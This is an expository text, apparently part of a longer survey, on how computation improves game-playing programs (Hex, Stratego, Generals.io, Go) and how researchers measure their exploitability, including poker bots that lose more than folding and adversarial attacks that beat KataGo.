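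Thinking times are also ambiguous, because players can plan their next move while the opponent's clock is running. Russek and colleagues found that people think more in positions where thinking helps more, but they do not know how players recognise those positions. Players might estimate the value of further thought, or they might slow down whenever a position looks dangerous.

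## How strong programs become, and how far from equilibrium they stay

Researchers can measure exactly how much computation a program uses and change that amount while keeping everything else the same, whereas a chess record doesn't show how much a person calculated before moving. They can also run the program on any position to see what it would do, so they can look for its weaknesses systematically.

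### What more computation buys

The clearest early measurements come from programs modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, Go and shogi. In these programs, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a tree search improves on the suggested moves, and the network learns from games the program plays against itself.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 such programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had 2,800 saved versions play each other. Elo ratings summarise the results. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of

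1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Below a certain amount of training, the programs played no better than at random. Above it, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until the programs played perfectly. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. On the 9×9 board, training a program to play perfectly took just under three hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

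A Hex program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that the same figure arises when two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. Each number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with twice as many wins two thirds of the time. Hex players may similarly be drawing from a pool of plans that grows with their computation, though one matching figure is weak evidence for that.

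Training can also replace search during play. With ten times as much training, a program needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This surprised Jones at first, because searching before a single move takes so much less computation than training. But training has to improve the program's choices in all positions, not just the one being searched.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of growth in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. If two programs have used C₁ and C₂ units of training computation, and each has the best network size for its budget, the first one's expected score is

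C₁^α / (C₁^α + C₂^α).

The exponent α was 0.55 in both games. Jones's results for Hex correspond to about 1.3, so added computation increased playing strength much more in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference.

| Game | Rating points for ten times the computation | Expected score with twice the opponent's computation | Expected score with ten times the opponent's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
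| Hex | about 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | about 220 | 59% | 78% |

The best network size also grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in computation. In both studies the gains stopped only when programs came close to the perfect play that other software could provide. Researchers have no perfect player to compare against in the larger games they now study, so they compare programs with the best human players.

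### Stratego for under 8,000 dollars

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. The opponent learns a piece's type only when it fights. Poker programs that re-solve during play keep a separate probability for each possible hand, but a Stratego program can't do this for each possible arrangement because there are more than 10^33 of them.

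Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe a program called Ataraxos that draws samples instead. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them, both through self-play. A third learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It samples likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
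2. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements and plays on for up to 40 plies, using its own network for both sides.
3. It averages its estimates of the resulting positions to get a value for each candidate.
4. It shifts probability towards the better candidates with one step of magnetic mirror descent, and picks its move at random using the new probabilities.

Training the Stratego program Ataraxos took 16 GPUs for a week and four more for four days, and cost less than 8,000 dollars at 2025 prices. The researchers estimate that training DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, would have cost between 3 and 4.5 million dollars at the same prices. DeepNash learned from 5.5 billion games and Ataraxos from about 160 million. DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met at the 2023 world championship.

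Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 world championship it won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

| Search before each move | Seconds per move on one GPU | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 10 plies, 200 simulated continuations | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 40 plies, 200 continuations | 0.50 | 2189 |
| 40 plies, 1,000 continuations (used against Niemeijer) | 1.26 | 2218 |
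| The same, without a pull towards the network's own choices | 1.26 | 1733 |

The longest search used about 300 times as much computation as the network alone and gained 123 rating points, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the network. The differences between the three searches that keep the pull are close to the margin of error. Sokota and colleagues warn that ratings understate differences in strength in Stratego, because good players have to randomise.

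Ataraxos's simulated continuations assume that the opponent plays like its own network. A search that relies on them completely finds moves that exploit that network's habits but fail against anyone else. Ataraxos normally limits this with a penalty for moving far from the network's original choices. Without the penalty, it played far worse than with no search at all, as the last row of the table shows.

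### A real-time game on four GPUs

Generals.io is an online game in which two players expand their territory across a grid and try to capture each other's base. They see only their own squares and the adjacent ones, and both move at the same time every half second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four GPUs. It learned only from whether it won or lost, without copying human games. During play it ran on a laptop.

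The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games.

| Opponents | Won | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players rated below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% |
| Human players rated 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa, whom many players consider the best ever | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu, another top player | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |

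Straka and colleagues also tested how much computation can replace a designer's knowledge. They gave some training runs extra rewards for intermediate goals. After 24 hours on one GPU, these runs were ahead of those without the rewards by 150 rating points on average, but after 48 hours the lead was 90. The final program had no such rewards and trained on about ten times as much play as these runs.

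When information is hidden, even equilibrium play loses some games to guesses that happen to be right, so a program can lose a quarter of its games to the best human player without playing badly. Match scores therefore can't show how close a program is to equilibrium.

### Exact and approximate exploitability

To measure a program's exploitability, researchers look for its best response. Let b₁ be the average amount that a best-responding opponent wins when moving first against the program, and b₂ the average amount when moving second. The program's exploitability is

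(b₁ + b₂) / 2.

The game may favor one side, but that advantage cancels out in this sum because the opponent plays both sides. Researchers can therefore measure exploitability without solving the game.

Finding a best response is easier than finding an equilibrium. The program's strategy is fixed, so its moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities, and only one player still has decisions to make. The best response can then be found by backward induction, except that the responder has to choose a single action for all the positions in an information set, weighting each position by how likely the program's strategy makes it. The calculation has to cover the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for limit hold'em and infeasible for no-limit hold'em, which can have more than 10^160 decision points.

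In larger games, researchers search for a good response instead of the best one. Suppose a program plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins 0.1 per round on average. A search that tried only rock and scissors would find average results of 0 and −0.1, and the program would look safe. A best response wins at least as much as any other response, so an approximate search gives a lower bound on exploitability, and failing to find a winning response does not show that none exists.

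### Poker programs that did worse than folding

In 2016 the leading programs for no-limit hold'em solved a simplified version of the game and used the solution in the real one. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four of them with a simple opponent that knows the program's strategy but not its cards. The opponent keeps a probability for each of the hands that the program might hold, and after every action it asks how often the program would have acted that way with each hand. It then chooses its own action as if nobody would bet again. It values a bet of size a at

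f × P + (1 − f) × [w × (P + a) − (1 − w) × (c + a)],

where P is the pot, c is the amount needed to call, f is the chance that the program folds, and w is the chance of winning if it doesn't fold. If the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, the program folds 60% of the time and the opponent otherwise wins 20% of the time, then a bet of 10 is worth 6 − 1.6 = 4.4.

The table shows how much this opponent won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

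| Program | Opponent only folds or calls | Opponent can use 56 bet sizes in every round | Opponent can use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every program lost at least four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in that year's computer poker competition, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three.

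The last two columns show how much a lower bound depends on the search. An opponent that can bet in every round has more options than one that has to wait, yet it won only an eighth as much from the 2013 program. It bets greedily in the early rounds, which makes the program fold before it has put much money in the pot.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but considered only two bet sizes. An opponent limited to those sizes lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a best response with the same bets would win 90. When the opponent could use other sizes late in the hand, it won 2,403.

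Most of the losses of the four competition programs came from grouping similar hands together. Against the 2014 program, for example, bets outside its simplified game won nothing extra. All these programs are older than Libratus and DeepStack, which re-solve parts of the game during play, so the figures don't cover later poker programs.

### Training an opponent to find the weaknesses

The poker method relies on a rule of thumb about how betting continues. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead froze the program under test and used a neural network and tree search to train a second program solely to beat it. This approach works for almost any two-player zero-sum game. They compared both methods on simple hold'em strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate.

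| Strategy under test | Share of exploitability found by the poker method | Share found by the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always call | 99.1% | 69% |
| Choose at random | 64.6% | 98.9% |

The poker method does well against a player who always calls because it assumes its opponent will always call. Against a random player, it misses a third of the possible winnings because it doesn't plan more than one action ahead.

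Training an opponent is slow. In Leduc hold'em it takes 150 seconds, while an exact calculation takes 30 millionths of a second. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program's quality. In chess, the trained opponent learned to beat an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not the later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a first game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

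Researchers still train opponents against a program when the game is too large for exact measurement. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten opponents against each program and reports the most successful one, because the largest winnings give the tightest lower bound on how exploitable the program is. It also checks whether the trained opponent does worse against the program than the program does against itself, which would show that the search had fallen short.

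### Seven thousand training runs

Until recently, most researchers believed that ordinary self-play learning was unsuitable for games with hidden information. These methods, called policy gradient methods, make the moves that led to wins more likely. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays too much rock learns to play more paper, then more scissors, and may keep cycling without ever playing all three equally often. Timbers and colleagues had seen such a failure in Leduc hold'em, where a policy gradient program with default settings became slightly more exploitable than a player who chose at random.

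Researchers therefore adapted methods with mathematical guarantees to neural networks. One family repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier strategies. Another collects earlier strategies and trains a best response to an equilibrium among them. A third uses counterfactual regret minimization. Researchers could not easily tell which worked best, because they tested the methods on tiny games or reported matches between programs.

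*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five much larger games. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves, and the fifth is a bluffing game with dice. Each has between 6 and 27 million information sets, tens of thousands of times as many as Leduc hold'em.

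One study compared seven learning methods, three of them generic policy gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent. The researchers first tried 50 settings of each method in each game, running each setting three times. They then ran the five best settings for each method and game ten more times from new random starts, so that a lucky first run couldn't decide the result. The total was 7,000 runs.

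None of the specialised methods did better than the generic ones. The method based on regret minimization was far behind in all five games. The method that collects strategies sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, but did poorly in most of the other games. Two more did as well as the generic methods in a few cases. Playing the trained programs against each other gave a similar ranking.

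The result contradicted the belief that generic methods can't work in these games. It also suggests that they had seemed to fail because they need a stronger push towards randomness than researchers normally use in one-player problems, and because in earlier comparisons they were often baselines that nobody had tuned carefully. The result concerns only methods that learn with neural networks. Ordinary regret minimization can still solve games of this size almost exactly, and Rudolph and colleagues used it to compute the equilibria they compared the programs with.

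Four of the five games are alike, and the experiment included only one version of each specialised method, although dozens exist. The team expected the generic methods to win and did all the tuning, but it published its settings and code so that others can check. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, when the programs were probably still improving. Since then, generic methods have produced Ataraxos and the Generals.io program, which play far larger games better than the best people, and this supports the experiment's conclusion.

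### Go programs that lose to a weak player

Go has no hidden information, and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Tony Wang and co-workers nevertheless trained an opponent in 2023 that beat it in 97% of games. Amateurs can easily beat this opponent, but it defeats KataGo by leading it into one kind of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. An attacker can beat KataGo by letting it build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. People can learn to use this attack, and a beginner can learn to defend against it. The same attack worked on several other Go programs.

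*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was already in use: KataGo's developer had added hand-written positions based on the attack to a small fraction of the program's training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker against the program and then the program against the attacker. For the third, they built a strong Go program with a vision transformer, in case the usual type of neural network caused the weakness.

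The first two defences stopped the original attack almost completely. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program. In the table, search steps measure how much computation the program under attack does before each move. Just 64 steps are enough for KataGo to play better than any human.

| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
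| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attacks were new forms of the ring. The forms look only slightly different to a person, but what the programs had learned about one did not carry over to the next. The attacker that won 91% of its games used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

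More search helped the program, but not reliably. The attacker that won 81% of games against the program at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. Other attackers still won about half their games when the program used more than a thousand times the search it needs to beat the best human players.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The least-trained attackers in the table used about 5% as much computation as the programs they beat, and the one that won 42% of its games used 26%. But an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate, with less computation, many different attacks to train against, or using learning methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as DeepNash's.

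### Why strong programs can be easy to exploit

A match score is an average over the positions that come up against particular opponents, while exploitability depends on how the program does against the opponent best able to beat it. Suppose a program plays very well except in one type of position, which comes up in one of every 10,000 ordinary games. The flaw hardly affects its rating, but an opponent who can steer the game into that type of position wins almost every time.

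Self-play tends to leave such gaps, because a program that plays only against itself gets little practice in positions that its own play rarely reaches. Firms in an experience-based equilibrium have the same problem, since their estimates need to be right only in situations that recur. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness in Go, because the weakness persisted with a different type of network.

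The rating curves for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago show how computation improves play against similar opponents, because they come from games between programs that learned in the same way and may share the same blind spots. Strength against such opponents and closeness to equilibrium have to agree only at perfect play, where a player has no weakness to find. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, when they had language models write new search methods for games. A method tested against a fixed opponent may succeed by exploiting that opponent's flaws, so each time the new methods mastered an opponent, the researchers replaced it with the current champion.

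The least exploitable strategy need not win the most, as the hold'em strategies with different numbers of buckets already showed. In the poker competition, Act1 was the least exploitable of the four programs but lost to Slumbot. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues had a nearly unexploitable strategy play the policy gradient program that was worse than random, and the nearly unexploitable strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

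In chess or Go, exploitability can mislead. If a program always plays the same moves and a single line beats it, a best response wins every game, so the program is as exploitable as one that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how hard the weakness is to find, for example by the amount of training an attacker needs. The figures for Go are measurements of this kind, but they cover only known attacks, and one that is easier to find may exist.

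Stratego is much too large for anyone to measure exactly how far Ataraxos is from equilibrium, so the evidence comes from people who tried to beat it. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned 100 dollars for each win and 50 for each draw. This was a harder test than an ordinary match, but 20 games by one person are still a small search compared with training a program to attack it, which is how the weakness in Go was discovered. During development, Sokota and colleagues found that when they reduced the push towards randomness too quickly, Ataraxos improved fast at first but then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.
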